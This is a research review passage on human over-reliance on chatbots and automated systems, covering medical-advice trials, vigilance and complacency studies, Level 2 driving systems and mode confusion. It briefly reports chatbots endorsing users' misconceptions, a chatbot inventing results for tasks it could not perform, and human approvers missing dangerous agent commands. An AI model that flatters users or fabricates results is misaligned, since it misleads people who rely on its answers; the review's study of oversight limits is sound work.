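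All of these rates describe deliberate persuasion. A chatbot that makes an ordinary mistake has no instructions to defend it, and a user who challenges it may well get a correction. The results therefore show how much a chatbot can mislead people when it keeps defending an error, and they probably overstate how often chatbots mislead people by accident.

A more common danger is that the chatbot agrees with a mistake the user has already made, a tendency known as sycophancy. In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo (2025) compared two chatbots that novices used on a complex problem-solving task, one set up to endorse their misconceptions and the other to correct them. Unhelpful over-reliance occurred in 47.4% of interactions with the agreeable chatbot and 3% of those with the other. Participants rated the two as equally helpful and reliable, and 71% did not notice the sycophancy. Users have little reason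 to check the chatbot's answer when it confirms what they already thought.

### Doctors given flawed advice

Even experts miss some errors in a chatbot's advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All of them had taken a 20-hour course on language models that included how to evaluate the models' output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictional patients and could consult GPT-4o's recommendations alongside conventional resources. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations. About 70% of participants in each group consulted the chatbot's advice, according to NEJM Clinician, a digest of medical research.

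Physicians who received the flawed advice scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those who received the unaltered advice. The gap was 14 points after statistical adjustment. Their leading diagnosis was right in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% for the other group. These averages cover all six patients, although the advice was flawed for only three. If both groups did equally well on the other three, the errors lowered reasoning scores by about 28 points on the patients with flawed advice.

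Both groups had access to GPT-4o, so the trial can't show whether flawed advice was worse than none. Some of the gap may exist because physicians given wrong advice missed out on useful help, rather than because the advice spoiled diagnoses they would have got right alone. With only 44 participants, the size of the effect is also uncertain. But the participants were trained, knew that chatbots make mistakes, and were free to ignore the advice.

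In *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy*, a 2025 paper in NEJM AI, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues showed 300 people without medical training answers to medical questions. Some answers came from doctors and others from a language model, whose answers physicians had graded for accuracy. Participants rated even the model's low-accuracy answers about as valid and trustworthy as the doctors' answers, and often said they would follow them. Nobody had to act on the advice, so the study measured trust and intentions rather than reliance.

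### When the right answer gets lost

Bean, Payne and colleagues studied how people use chatbot advice without planting errors in it. Their randomised study, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, appeared in Nature Medicine in February 2026 and involved 1,298 adults in the UK. Participants imagined being the patient in a scenario written by doctors, such as a student who suddenly gets a severe headache at the cinema. They listed the conditions they thought might be responsible and chose what to do, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Three groups each used a different model (GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 or Cohere's Command R+). A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet search or their own knowledge.

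The three models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3% when given the full scenarios directly. Participants using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course of action in less than 44.2%. They chose the right course of action about as often as the control group, but the control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times theirs.

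The transcripts suggest causes other than trust in bad advice. The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations, partly because users left out symptoms. Of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, 16 began with incomplete information, and the user added more later in only 7 of those.

Participants then discarded many of the models' correct suggestions, almost as readily as the incorrect ones. On average, the models suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct, while participants listed 1.33, of which 38.7% were correct.

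Someone who copied down every condition the chatbot suggested would have named a relevant one about twice as often as the real participants did, though they would also have listed more wrong ones. Some over-reliance probably occurred, since one participant explained a choice by saying that the AI "seemed pretty confident". But the study did not measure how often people accepted wrong suggestions, so its main results can't be used as an over-reliance rate.

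The same problem may affect doctors. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a language model helped physicians in family, internal and emergency medicine diagnose patients better than conventional resources did. Bean and colleagues cite the trial as evidence that the model did not. The remedy in such cases is a chatbot that asks about missing symptoms, as a doctor does, and then makes clear which possibility matters most, rather than more suspicion from users. This would address both losses in the transcripts.

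### Good advice that people reject

In most of these experiments, people rejected right answers less often than they accepted wrong ones. Shaw and Nave's participants overrode 7% of the right advice they consulted in the first puzzle experiment, and failed to follow about 20% of it in the untimed version of the second. But these participants had chosen to open the chat, often presumably because they were stuck. The trivia experts in Gor and colleagues' study, who had settled on an answer first, rejected right answers more often than they accepted wrong ones.

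People may be similarly reluctant to follow financial advice. *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026) describes an experiment in which 400 people chose a pension portfolio, received an AI recommendation and could then revise their choice. Their final distance from the recommendation depended mainly on their starting distance. A person who started ten points further away than another finished about nine points further away, which suggests that most people stayed close to their first choice. Adding a written rationale made no detectable difference.

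The right pension portfolio depends on how much risk a person is willing to take, so choices in this study can't be scored as right or wrong like puzzle answers, and ignoring the recommendation is not necessarily under-reliance. The study does suggest that people defer less to a chatbot when they have already made their own choice, so the high acceptance rates from puzzles and physics questions may not apply to every kind of advice.

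### From the laboratory to ordinary use

In Shaw and Nave's puzzles, the chatbot was wrong about half the time. Few people would keep using a chatbot that was wrong that often, so the puzzles exaggerate how many bad decisions people make with chatbots in ordinary use. If people accept 80% of wrong answers, a chatbot that is wrong 50 times in 100 misleads them 40 times, but one that is wrong 5 times in 100 misleads them 4 times.

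Frequent errors may also make people more careful than they would be in ordinary use, at least if they find out about the errors. Among the participants in Jones and colleagues' study who were told the correct answers, those whose adviser had always been right were three times as likely to accept its next wrong answer as those whose adviser had always been wrong. People may therefore accept a larger share of wrong answers from a chatbot that seldom errs than they did in the laboratory. But a chatbot that gives 5 wrong answers in 100 can mislead people at most 5 times in 100, however much they trust it. Greater accuracy should reduce the total number of bad decisions unless people respond by asking about matters where a mistake does more damage.

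The stakes in these studies were low. Bean and colleagues paid participants £2.25 each, and nobody in their study was ill. Shaw and Nave's third experiment suggests that people would be more careful with more to lose, although 58% acceptance is still high. But someone with real chest pain is also frightened and in a hurry, and Bean and colleagues acknowledge that written scenarios leave out this urgency and stress.

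Laboratory rules also restrict checking. Jones and colleagues told participants not to use outside sources, which they could have searched at home. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) describes a more natural set-up, in which participants had a search engine next to the chatbot and researchers recorded what they did. The chatbot's replies still contained planted misinformation in every task. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), which compares earlier experiments, lists several that recorded whether people accepted a wrong answer but not whether they tried to verify it. Such experiments can't show whether a person never checked the answer or checked it and still believed it.

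Most of the studies also lasted a single session, while many people use the same chatbot every day. *Tailored to you* (2026) studied repeated sessions with personalised and ordinary chatbots, and found that people became slightly more inclined to take the advice as the sessions went on. The study did not test whether the advice was right, so the increase may have been justified.

The models were also older than those now in use. GPT-4o and Llama 3 date from 2024, and GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 from 2025. Newer models make fewer mistakes, so people encounter fewer wrong answers. There is less reason to think that people have become better at spotting the remaining mistakes, which are likely to be harder to notice because the obvious ones are the easiest for developers to find and fix.

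### Error rates on advice questions

The number of bad decisions depends on how often chatbots give wrong advice as well as how often people accept it. The error rate varies greatly with what people ask. In Bean and colleagues' scenarios, the models working alone failed to name a relevant condition about 5% of the time but recommended the wrong course of action about 44% of the time. Of the three models, Llama 3 was the best at naming conditions and the worst at recommending what to do. Knowing whether to call an ambulance may matter more to a patient than knowing the name of the illness.

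Wording also affects the advice chatbots give. Two participants in the same study described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain, in very similar terms. The chatbot advised one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. Live Science's *'Rectal garlic insertion for immune support'* reports that popular chatbots often fail to recognise false health claims phrased in confident medical language. A test that uses plain, neutral questions would miss these errors.

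*Dr. GPT Will See You Now, but Should It?* (2025) identifies the lack of rigorous tests on everyday health questions as an important gap. Researchers have begun to run such tests. The Nightly's *Medical advice from AI chatbots under microscope in study* describes two, published in BMJ Open and JAMA Network Open, in which chatbots answered both open-ended and closed medical questions. The newspaper says the results warrant a lot of scepticism.

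Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, and they expect newer models to do better on medical benchmarks. Their figures therefore probably understate how well the models in use at the end of 2026 perform. But better models don't guarantee that users now get the right answer. The 2024 models already named a relevant condition 95% of the time when given the whole scenario, and most of the drop in accuracy came when users consulted them in conversation.

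### Harm outside the laboratory

These experiments counted wrong answers to puzzles, wrong diagnoses of fictional patients and wrong choices in imagined emergencies. None measured harm in ordinary life, such as missed treatments or lost money.

*When LLMs Can't Help* (2025) describes a trial that was closer to daily life, a seven-week randomised study in 2024 of a nutrition chatbot that people used on their phones while logging their meals and answering a weekly mood questionnaire. The researchers compared participants' first and last weeks. A trial like this can show whether a chatbot improves people's diets, but it was not designed to measure how often people followed wrong advice or what happened when they did.

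Ibrahim and colleagues cite an example with real consequences, in which lawyers submitted a court brief containing six cases that a language model had invented. A search of a legal database would have exposed all six. Such errors are easier to discover in court filings, which judges and opposing lawyers check, than in medical decisions made at home, because few people check what a patient did after asking a chatbot about a headache.

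Researchers can't ethically plant dangerous advice in real patients' conversations to measure the harm it does. They could instead follow consenting people who ask chatbots about real symptoms, and compare the advice with what a doctor later finds. Unlike the crash data, which leave out trips that ended safely, these records would include conversations that ended well.

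## Vigilance and complacency: why checking falls as a system improves

Regular users return to the same chatbot for months, as owners do with a car, and it usually serves them well. Psychologists who study how people monitor machines describe two ways that checking declines. The vigilance decrement means that people get worse at detecting rare signals the longer they watch for them. Complacency develops as people gain experience with a system that rarely fails.

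A break helps with the vigilance decrement but does little for complacency, since a driver who trusts the car too much before the break will probably still do so afterwards. The difference matters for chatbots because few people watch one for an hour without pause, but many have asked a chatbot hundreds of questions.

### Watching for rare signals

The British psychologist Norman Mackworth demonstrated the vigilance decrement in 1948. He became interested in the problem because wartime radar operators had missed submarines late in their watches. In his clock test, observers spent two hours watching a plain dial whose pointer moved in small equal steps, one each second. Occasionally the pointer jumped twice the usual distance, and they had to press a key. They missed more of these double jumps after the first half-hour than during it. *The Rise of the AI Co-Pilot*, a Communications of the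 ACM article on what AI designers can learn from aviation, summarizes the classic result as showing that even highly motivated people struggle to watch for rare events for more than about half an hour.

The double jumps were easy to see, and the observers had no automated system to rely on, so neither difficulty nor misplaced trust can explain the misses. The remaining explanation is the time spent watching. Sharpe and Tyndall (2025) argue in *The Sustained Attention Paradox* that perfect vigilance is impossible for humans. If they are right, training may improve a driver's attention but cannot make it last through a three-hour motorway journey.

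"Ironies of Automation", a 1983 paper by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, made this weakness part of a wider argument about automation in industrial plants and flight decks. Designers automate what they can and leave the operator to monitor the automation and take over when it fails. People are bad at monitoring. Taking over is also difficult, because operators have been attending to something else and first have to work out what is going on. Their skills have faded from lack of use, and the unusual situation demands more skill than the routine work did.

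Communications of the ACM gives the example of China Airlines Flight 006 in 1985. The crew of the Boeing 747 relied on the autopilot during an engine failure. This contributed to the pilot's disorientation, and the aircraft plunged 30,000 feet out of control.

Better automation does not solve Bainbridge's problem. If a system fails half as often, the operator watches for twice as long between failures and gets half as much practice at handling them. Airlines compensate by training pilots in simulators, where instructors introduce faults. People who buy a Level 2 car usually get no such training.

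### Learned trust in a steady system

Unlike Mackworth's observers, the participants in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) had a machine to rely on. Forty people worked through a simple flight simulation on a personal computer for four half-hour sessions. They did a tracking task by hand, managed the fuel, and supervised an automated routine that detected system malfunctions. They were supposed to catch any malfunctions the routine missed. For some participants, the routine's reliability stayed either high or low, and for others it switched between the two every ten minutes.

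After about 20 minutes, participants whose routine had constant reliability were substantially worse at catching its failures than participants whose routine varied in reliability. The vigilance decrement cannot explain this gap, because both groups had been working for the same length of time. People who only had to monitor the system caught failures very efficiently, however reliable the routine was. Participants apparently neglected the constant routine because they were paying attention to their other work.

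This experiment compared steady reliability with changing reliability, and some of the steady routines performed poorly. It is therefore stronger evidence that people stop checking a system that has become predictable. It is weaker evidence that they check a 99% reliable system less than a 90% reliable one, though it is the usual starting point for the claim that people check good systems less.

In a 2010 review, Parasuraman and the psychologist Dietrich Manzey concluded that complacency appears when other tasks compete for a person's attention, that it affects experts as well as novices, and that practice alone does not cure it. Drivers using a Level 2 system have only one job, watching the road, but when bored they take up a second task, often on a phone.

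### A month with a Volvo

IIHS and the AgeLab at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) tested whether drivers behave this way by lending Volvo S90s to volunteers in the Boston area for four weeks. The cars had adaptive cruise control and Pilot Assist, a Level 2 system that Volvo designed for drivers who keep their hands on the wheel. Cameras filmed the drivers, and analysts noted when they had both hands off the wheel and when they were using a phone, eating, grooming or doing something else that occupied their eyes and hands.

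The first study, *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial* (Reagan, Teoh and colleagues, 2021), had ten drivers. The figures that became well known come from an IIHS press release, *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020). IIHS reported that after a month with Pilot Assist, drivers were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement as at the start, and over 12 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel as when driving manually. IIHS later found errors in the video coding, had all the Volvo footage recoded, and raised the figures to more than 3 times and 17 times.

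IIHS describes the figure of 17 as a comparison with the beginning of the study. *Rinse and repeat*, a follow-up report by the same team (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2024), gives 17.4 for the comparison with manual driving in the same two weeks and 9.55 for the comparison with the beginning. Both are odds ratios, which are close to ratios of likelihood when a behaviour is rare.

The follow-up compared these ten drivers, now called group A, with two new groups. The table gives the share of driving time on motorway-type roads. The figure before each arrow is for the first two weeks, and the figure after it is for the last two. The hours are group totals.

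| | Group A (10 drivers) | Group B (10 drivers) | Group C (9 drivers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distracted, driving manually | 12.1% → 16.8% | 12.8% → 9.6% | 15.2% → 18.7% |
| Distracted, using Pilot Assist | 5.7% → 18.8% | 7.4% → 24.7% | 31.8% → 33.7% |
| Both hands off the wheel, using Pilot Assist | 0.5% → 6.2% | 0.1% → 0.0% | 1.5% → 2.0% |
| Hours of Pilot Assist | 1.6 → 1.0 | 2.4 → 0.6 | 18.0 → 7.9 |

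Groups A and B began cautiously. They were distracted less often with Pilot Assist than without it in the first fortnight, but more often with it in the second. As they relaxed, Group A's drivers took their hands off the wheel and handled their phones more. Group B's drivers kept at least one hand on the wheel and used their phones and the car's controls less, but the share of time they spent on activities such as eating and grooming rose from 1.1% to 24.0%.

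From the first fortnight, group C's drivers were distracted for about a third of their Pilot Assist time, roughly twice as much as when they drove manually. Their trust may still have built up with use, during the first few trips, because a two-week average would hide such a change. On the roads the researchers analysed, they averaged two hours each with the system in that fortnight, while drivers in groups A and B averaged less than 20 minutes each in the entire month.

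Other explanations are possible because the groups differed in several ways. Volvo dealers had updated the software twice before group C drove the cars, and the first update seems to have kept the automatic steering on in places where it used to switch off. The researchers had also changed how they recruited drivers, and their training for group C emphasised the system's benefits, whereas earlier training had emphasised its limits. The journal version, *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2025), suggests that spending a lot of time on roads where the system works well may have led to the early distraction.

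The large multiples also come from very little driving. Group A used Pilot Assist for one hour in total in the last two weeks, so the 6.2% of that time spent driving hands-free was less than four minutes. Group A's odds of being distracted in any way rose to 3.28 times their earlier level, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.96 to 11.2, which includes 1, meaning no change. Group B's interval, from 1.20 to 15.8, just excludes 1.

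Drivers also used the automation less in the second fortnight, which could have skewed the results. If wary drivers tried Pilot Assist, disliked it and switched it off for good, the later recordings would come mostly from drivers who had trusted it all along. Average distraction would then rise even if nobody had changed. Reagan and colleagues think this probably did widen the differences in the first study.

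Adaptive cruise control, which leaves the steering to the driver, produced smaller and less consistent changes. This suggests that handing over the steering matters, though the drivers seldom used cruise control on its own. Reagan and colleagues also cite some contrary evidence from a 2023 study by McDonnell and others, in which drivers had six weeks to get used to partial automation but still worked harder with it than when driving manually. Their workload had fallen since their first drive only on the simpler of the motorways tested.

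These findings don't show that the Volvo drivers were in more danger. A driver who looks down to unwrap a sandwich is safer in a car that holds its lane than in one that doesn't, until something happens that the car can't handle. Reagan and colleagues say it is unclear whether partial automation makes drivers safer overall. They also cite a 2023 experiment in which drivers using partial automation took up other tasks and then did not recover from a sudden failure, although the researchers had told them to stay alert for one.

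### When a check is worth its cost

Calling someone complacent implies that they should have checked more, which raises the question of how much checking is enough. A simple rule is to check an answer when

p × d × L > c

where p is the chance that the answer is wrong, d is the chance that a check would catch the error, L is the loss if the error gets through, and c is the cost of checking. The left-hand side is the loss that a check prevents on average.

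Suppose a wrong answer from a chatbot would cost the user $200, and a check catches 60% of errors and takes $5 worth of time. If the chatbot is wrong 10% of the time, a check saves an average of 0.10 × 0.6 × $200 = $12, so the user should check. If it is wrong 2% of the time, a check saves an average of $2.40, which is less than the time is worth, so the user should skip it.

| | Wrong 10% of the time | Wrong 2% of the time |
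|---|---|---|
| Value of one check | $12 | $2.40 |
| Total cost if the user checks every answer | $1,300 | $660 |
| Total cost if the user checks none | $2,000 | $400 |

The $1,300 consists of $500 for checking and $800 for the four errors out of ten that the checks miss. With these values, checking costs more than it saves when the error rate is below about 4.2% (c divided by d × L).

Near that point, an improvement in the chatbot can do more damage to other people, even when its user makes no mistake in the arithmetic. At an error rate of 5%, the user checks everything and two errors in 100 answers get through. At 4%, the user stops checking and all four errors get through. The user's total cost still falls from $900 to $800. But if someone else pays for the errors, such as a client or a patient, that person's losses double from $400 to $800 while the user saves $500 in checking time.

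### The case for checking less

In 2000 Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki, who studied how people supervise machines, objected to how researchers were using the word "complacency". Someone who only occasionally glances at a reliable system may be checking it as often as they should. They will sometimes miss a failure that happens between glances, but that alone does not prove they were careless. To call them complacent, a researcher must first work out how often they should have looked and then show that they looked less often. *Complacency*, an article by the aviation consultancy Aerossurance, quotes Moray and Inagaki's warning that the behaviour "may rather be the fault of poor systems design".

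The objection applies to the 1993 flight simulation, in which researchers measured missed failures. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* addresses it by calculating the best way to divide attention in such a simulation, where one task is automated. According to the model, people should check the automated task equally often whatever its reliability. Applied to earlier experimental data, the model indicates that participants with constant, highly reliable automation divided their attention less well than they could have. This result depends on the penalties the model assigns, and the simpler rule above gives a different answer because under it the value of a check always falls with the error rate.

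Driving with a Level 2 system is an easier case to judge, because the loss in a serious crash is so large that a driver should keep watching the road even when failures are very rare. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a car needs its driver to step in once every 100,000 miles, a crash costs $1 million, and a watching driver prevents 60% of such crashes. Watching is then worth $6 a mile. A mile takes about a minute at motorway speed, and few drivers would value a minute of their attention that highly.

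A chatbot user who checks less as the chatbot improves has a better defence, provided they know p and L. They can get p wrong in several ways, such as by relying on a short run of good answers, which is weak evidence. If the error rate is 10% and checks catch 60% of errors, someone who checks 20 answers has a 29% chance of finding nothing wrong. If they then conclude that the error rate is 2% and stop checking, they lose $700 more per 100 answers than if they had kept checking.

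An accurate average error rate can also mislead users. Suppose a chatbot is wrong on 1% of 95 routine questions and on 21% of 5 obscure ones. Its average error rate is 2%, which is too low to justify checking every answer. But checking the answer to an obscure question is worth about $25, five times what it costs. It therefore makes sense to check only those five answers, but the user has to recognise which questions are obscure, and the chatbot's tone gives little help with that.

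People also misjudge L when they carry a habit from one kind of question to another. At a 2% error rate, a check isn't justified when L is $200, but it is worth $24 when the question is about a drug dose and a mistake could cost $2,000.

A near miss on an English railway shows how people can judge risk by past success. Aerossurance describes how, in May 2015, a team near Doncaster walked back from their place of work along a line that was open to trains, without incident. After lunch they assumed they could walk along it again without having the trains stopped, although one safe walk is very weak evidence about a rare and fatal event. All of them later agreed that complacency had played a part.

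The same article describes a proposal by the safety consultant Gemma Innes-Jones to replace the word "complacency" with two narrower ideas: failing to perceive a risk, and perceiving it but deciding to accept it. People who don't perceive the risk have the wrong p or L in the checking rule, while people who accept it may have both right and still decide that a check takes too much effort. Better information would help the first group but not the second, who need an easier check or a reason to care about the people who bear the loss.

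A low d can also look like complacency. Someone with no medical training who rereads a medical answer might catch only one error in ten. If L is $200 and c is $5, rereading is worthwhile only if the chatbot is wrong more than a quarter of the time. Below that error rate, a user who doesn't reread is behaving reasonably, and urging them to read more carefully would waste their time. They need a different kind of check, such as a call to a pharmacist.

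### Long sessions and AI agents

The vigilance decrement should matter little for ordinary chatbot questions. Reading an answer takes a minute or two, and the reader chooses when to begin and can pause without missing anything. Mackworth's observers had to keep watching for a signal that might come at any moment. This is an inference from the difference between the two tasks, but if it is right, reminders to take a break would do little for someone asking about a rash. Someone who has to approve 80 machine-written summaries in an afternoon has a task much more like the observers'.

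An AI agent carries out actions, such as running code, as well as answering questions. A person supervising one can miss a dangerous action among many harmless ones. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test in which 1,053 paid professional testers worked on tasks with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, and had to approve or refuse the commands it proposed. Partway through each session, one harmless request was replaced with a clearly dangerous one. The testers refused it only 13.6% of the time. They blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more requests.

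The decline looks like a vigilance decrement, but complacency would produce the same pattern. A tester who has approved 50 harmless commands has been watching for longer and also has more reason to expect the next one to be harmless. Giving some testers a rest before the dangerous command would help separate the two explanations, since rest should restore vigilance without removing the learned trust. Anthropic was also arguing for replacing manual approval with an automated check. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a developer normally would.

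Supervision of agents also fails for reasons other than fatigue and trust. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) describes a study of 36 people who oversaw agents at work. They ran tests and inspected the results, but they never produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect, and they sometimes misread the evidence they had. Their confidence was about the same on every task, although their success at finding defects varied greatly. In the terms of the checking rule, they put in c but had a low d. A visible failure could make them look harder, but the effect did not always last.

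### Checking chatbots over weeks and months

Complacency should carry over to chatbots better than the vigilance decrement does, because it comes from repeated experience and does not require long periods of monitoring. The conditions that produced it in the flight simulator are common in chatbot use. The answers look much the same from day to day, and people often ask because they are busy with something else.

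But chatbot users seldom find out whether an answer was right, and in the experiments by Jones and colleagues, a good record had no clear effect on people who did not get such feedback. Users may instead base their trust on how reliable the chatbot seems.

For *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (2025), Lee, Sarkar and colleagues surveyed 319 knowledge workers, who described 936 times they had used generative AI in their jobs. Workers with more confidence in the AI reported less critical thinking about its output, while those with more confidence in their own skills reported more (THE Journal, *Study Finds Generative AI Could Inhibit Critical Thinking*, 2025).

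Complacency would produce this pattern, but so would following the checking rule. When people trust an AI on a task it does well, p is low, and when they know the subject, d is high, which makes their checks more useful. The survey did not measure whether the workers' confidence was justified. It also relied on a single round of self-reports, so it cannot show that anyone's checking fell over time.

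*AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (Hümmer, Durner and colleagues, 2026), one of a few longer studies, surveyed students and staff at a German university three times in six months. The share who used AI every day rose from 52.4% to 95.7%. On the harder problems, people became less confident that they could prove an answer correct but remained confident that it was correct. On the most complex of the four test problems, only 47.8% of answers were right. The three surveys had 21, 36 and 23 respondents, and some people joined or left between them, so the changes may partly reflect who replied. The researchers also asked about people's ability to verify answers rather than recording whether they did so.

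*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) comes closer to measuring behaviour, because the researchers analysed what people wrote to a chatbot over a month. Agreement with the AI rose from 23.0% to 28.5%, though the extra agreement may have been deserved. Signs of independent thinking stayed at around 7%. Questioning rose from 12.8% to 17.7% by the second week, then slipped to 15.6% by the fourth, still above where it began.

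In *Tailored to you*, people rated the chatbot as more competent and more useful with each session, whether or not it was personalised. These ratings are evidence that their trust grew, which may or may not have led them to check its answers less.

None of these studies measured whether the same people checked fewer answers as a chatbot became more accurate. The idea that they do is an inference from flight simulators and cars. The chatbot studies are consistent with it but don't confirm it.

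A study of programmers offers some evidence against the expected fall in checking. *Screen Reader Programmers in the Vibe Coding Era* (2025) followed programmers who rely on software that reads the screen aloud through two weeks of using Copilot, a coding assistant. They rated their agreement that Copilot would not lead them into bad habits, such as accepting code they did not fully understand, and the average rating rose from 5.0 to 6.1. The researchers think the programmers had realised they needed to stay involved, and many took responsibility for reviewing and correcting the output. However, the ratings are the programmers' opinions of their own habits and cover only two weeks.

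Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports from usage records that people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let the agent run without approving its individual actions in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving every step to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong.

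The interpretation is plausible but not certain. An agent that runs without approvals gives its user more chances to interrupt, and many interruptions were not prompted by errors. In 17% of all interruptions the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help to continue alone. People who reach 750 sessions are also the ones who liked the product enough to stay.

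Programmers may also be a poor guide to how other users check AI output. Code often fails visibly when someone runs it, so a programmer who checks too little soon has a reason to check more. Someone who gets bad advice about a pension or a mild symptom seldom finds out so quickly.

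## Mode confusion: not knowing what the system is doing

Mode confusion is a user's mistaken belief about which state a system is in, and so about what it will do. This matters because how much supervision a system needs depends on what it is doing. A driver who believes the car is steering has no reason to steer, and someone who believes a chatbot has just searched the web has less reason to look up its answer. Crash records contain strong signs of mode confusion in drivers. AI companies have documented many hidden states in chatbots, but researchers have hardly begun to test how those states affect users.

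### Modes and mode errors

A mode is a configuration that determines how a device behaves and how it treats an input. With caps lock on, for example, a letter key types a capital instead of a lowercase letter. In a mode error, a person does something that would be right in one mode while the device is in another. According to *Mode Error in Supervisory Control*, a chapter in a textbook by David Woods, Nadine Sarter and others, mode errors require both a user who has lost track of the mode and a system that interprets the same input differently in different modes. Designers can therefore prevent these errors by changing the machine as well as training the user.

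The idea of mode confusion became prominent through research on airliners. A report for NASA by Sarter and Woods (1993) brought together their studies of how pilots work with cockpit automation, including the paper "How in the world did I ever get into that mode?" An autopilot can change mode by itself, for example when the aircraft reaches a chosen altitude, so pilots can lose track of the current mode without touching anything.

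SA Technologies, a situation-awareness consultancy, lists the crash of an Airbus A320 near Strasbourg in January 1992 as a possible mode error. The crew probably meant to descend at an angle of 3.3 degrees, which at their speed was about 800 feet a minute. But the autopilot was in a mode that controlled the rate of descent, so the 33 on the display meant 3,300 feet a minute. The aircraft hit a mountain, and 87 of the 96 people on board died. Airbus later changed the display to show the rate of descent with four digits.

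Mode confusion means being wrong about what a system is doing, rather than what it can do. A driver who thinks the automatic steering is on when it has switched off has this problem, even if they understand perfectly what the steering can do. Thinking that Autopilot will always stop for a parked fire engine is a mistake about the system's abilities. A good explanation on the day of purchase could correct that mistake, but drivers need to know about a change of state every time it happens.

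In *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants*, O'Brien, Santos Alves and colleagues (2025) screened 11,429 conversations about Python, from 2023 and 2024, with a free chatbot that could not open web pages, run code or remember earlier sessions. They found 450 in which the user seemed to assume an ability that the chatbot lacked. Some users, for example, pasted in a web address and asked the chatbot to use what was on the page. The chatbot explicitly refused in only a minority of these conversations, and in some of the others it made up a result. A few users may have been testing the chatbot rather than misunderstanding it.

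That chatbot never had web access, so the belief that it could read a page was always wrong. Current chatbots search the web for only some answers, so a user can know exactly what the product can do and still be wrong about what it did this time.

Some cases fall between ignorance and mode confusion. Ford told the NTSB that above 65 mph its adaptive cruise control does not slow for vehicles that were already stationary when the sensors detected them, to avoid braking for signs and bridges. The owner's manual does not mention this. A driver who has seen the car slow for a stopped vehicle at 60 mph could reasonably expect the same at 70. Both fatal BlueCruise crashes that the NTSB investigated were collisions with stationary vehicles at more than 70 mph, although the NTSB attributed them mainly to distraction, over-reliance and, in one case, alcohol.

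### How Autopilot drivers lost their automatic steering

In the crashes that NHTSA classified as inadvertent overrides, Autopilot's automatic steering (Autosteer) and cruise control were both on at first. The driver then turned the wheel hard enough to switch Autosteer off, apparently without meaning to take over. The cruise control stayed on, so the car held its speed much as before. The driver did not steer, and the car drifted out of its lane and usually off the road.

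NHTSA examined 55 of the 111 such crashes in detail. In 43 of them, the crash came less than five seconds after the override. The 55 crashes caused one recorded injury.

A small error in direction can cause a crash this quickly. A car travelling at 70 mph and pointing one degree away from its lane's direction moves sideways about half a metre per second. If it has 90 centimetres to spare on each side, it crosses the lane marking in less than two seconds.

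The design closely fits the textbook definition of a mode error. Tesla's steering-force monitoring counted a light pull on the wheel as evidence that the driver was attentive, but a harder pull switched off Autosteer. A driver trying to satisfy the monitoring could therefore disable Autosteer by pulling too hard.

NHTSA inferred what the drivers knew from vehicle data, which cannot record beliefs, and it says only that they "may have" switched off Autosteer unknowingly. Some drivers may have realised Autosteer was off and steered badly. The agency blamed the drivers' lack of engagement as well as the design. A driver watching the road could have noticed the car drifting without knowing which functions were on, so these crashes probably required both inattention and a mistaken belief about the steering.

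The other makers' systems that NHTSA tested avoid this problem because their lane centring resumes by itself. In its hands-free mode, BlueCruise accepts steering from the driver and stays on as long as the car remains in its lane. A careless nudge of the wheel therefore does not leave lane centring off without the driver knowing.

### Announced changes in hands-free cars

BlueCruise has a hands-free mode and a hands-required mode. The hands-free mode works only on mapped highways at up to 80 mph, and a camera checks where the driver is looking. The hands-required mode works on any type of road at up to 113 mph, and the car also monitors steering force. The instrument panel shows a different icon for each mode. If the driver accelerates past 80 mph in hands-free mode, the car switches to hands-required mode.

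After the switch to hands-required mode, the car still steers and controls its speed, so it may feel the same, but the driver now has to hold the wheel. The first alert for missing steering force is visual and comes after 15 seconds, in which a car at 80 mph travels more than half a kilometre. This confusion is less dangerous than the one in the Autopilot crashes because the car is still steering, but a driver who misses the switch loses the protection of having hands on the wheel at the speeds where Ford requires it. Two distinct icons show which mode is on, but drivers may not look at them.

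*Drivers' Response to Automation Initiated Disengagement in Real-World Hands-Free Driving*, by Gershon, Mehler and Reimer, recorded where drivers look when General Motors' hands-free system, Super Cruise, returns the steering to them. The researchers lent Cadillacs to 14 drivers in the Boston area for a month each in 2018 and 2019. The drivers covered 5,514 miles with Super Cruise on, and the system disengaged by itself 265 times, about once every 21 miles. Causes included roadworks, system failures and drivers accelerating too hard. The researchers analysed the 187 disengagements in which they could see the driver's eyes and hands and Super Cruise had been on for at least ten seconds.

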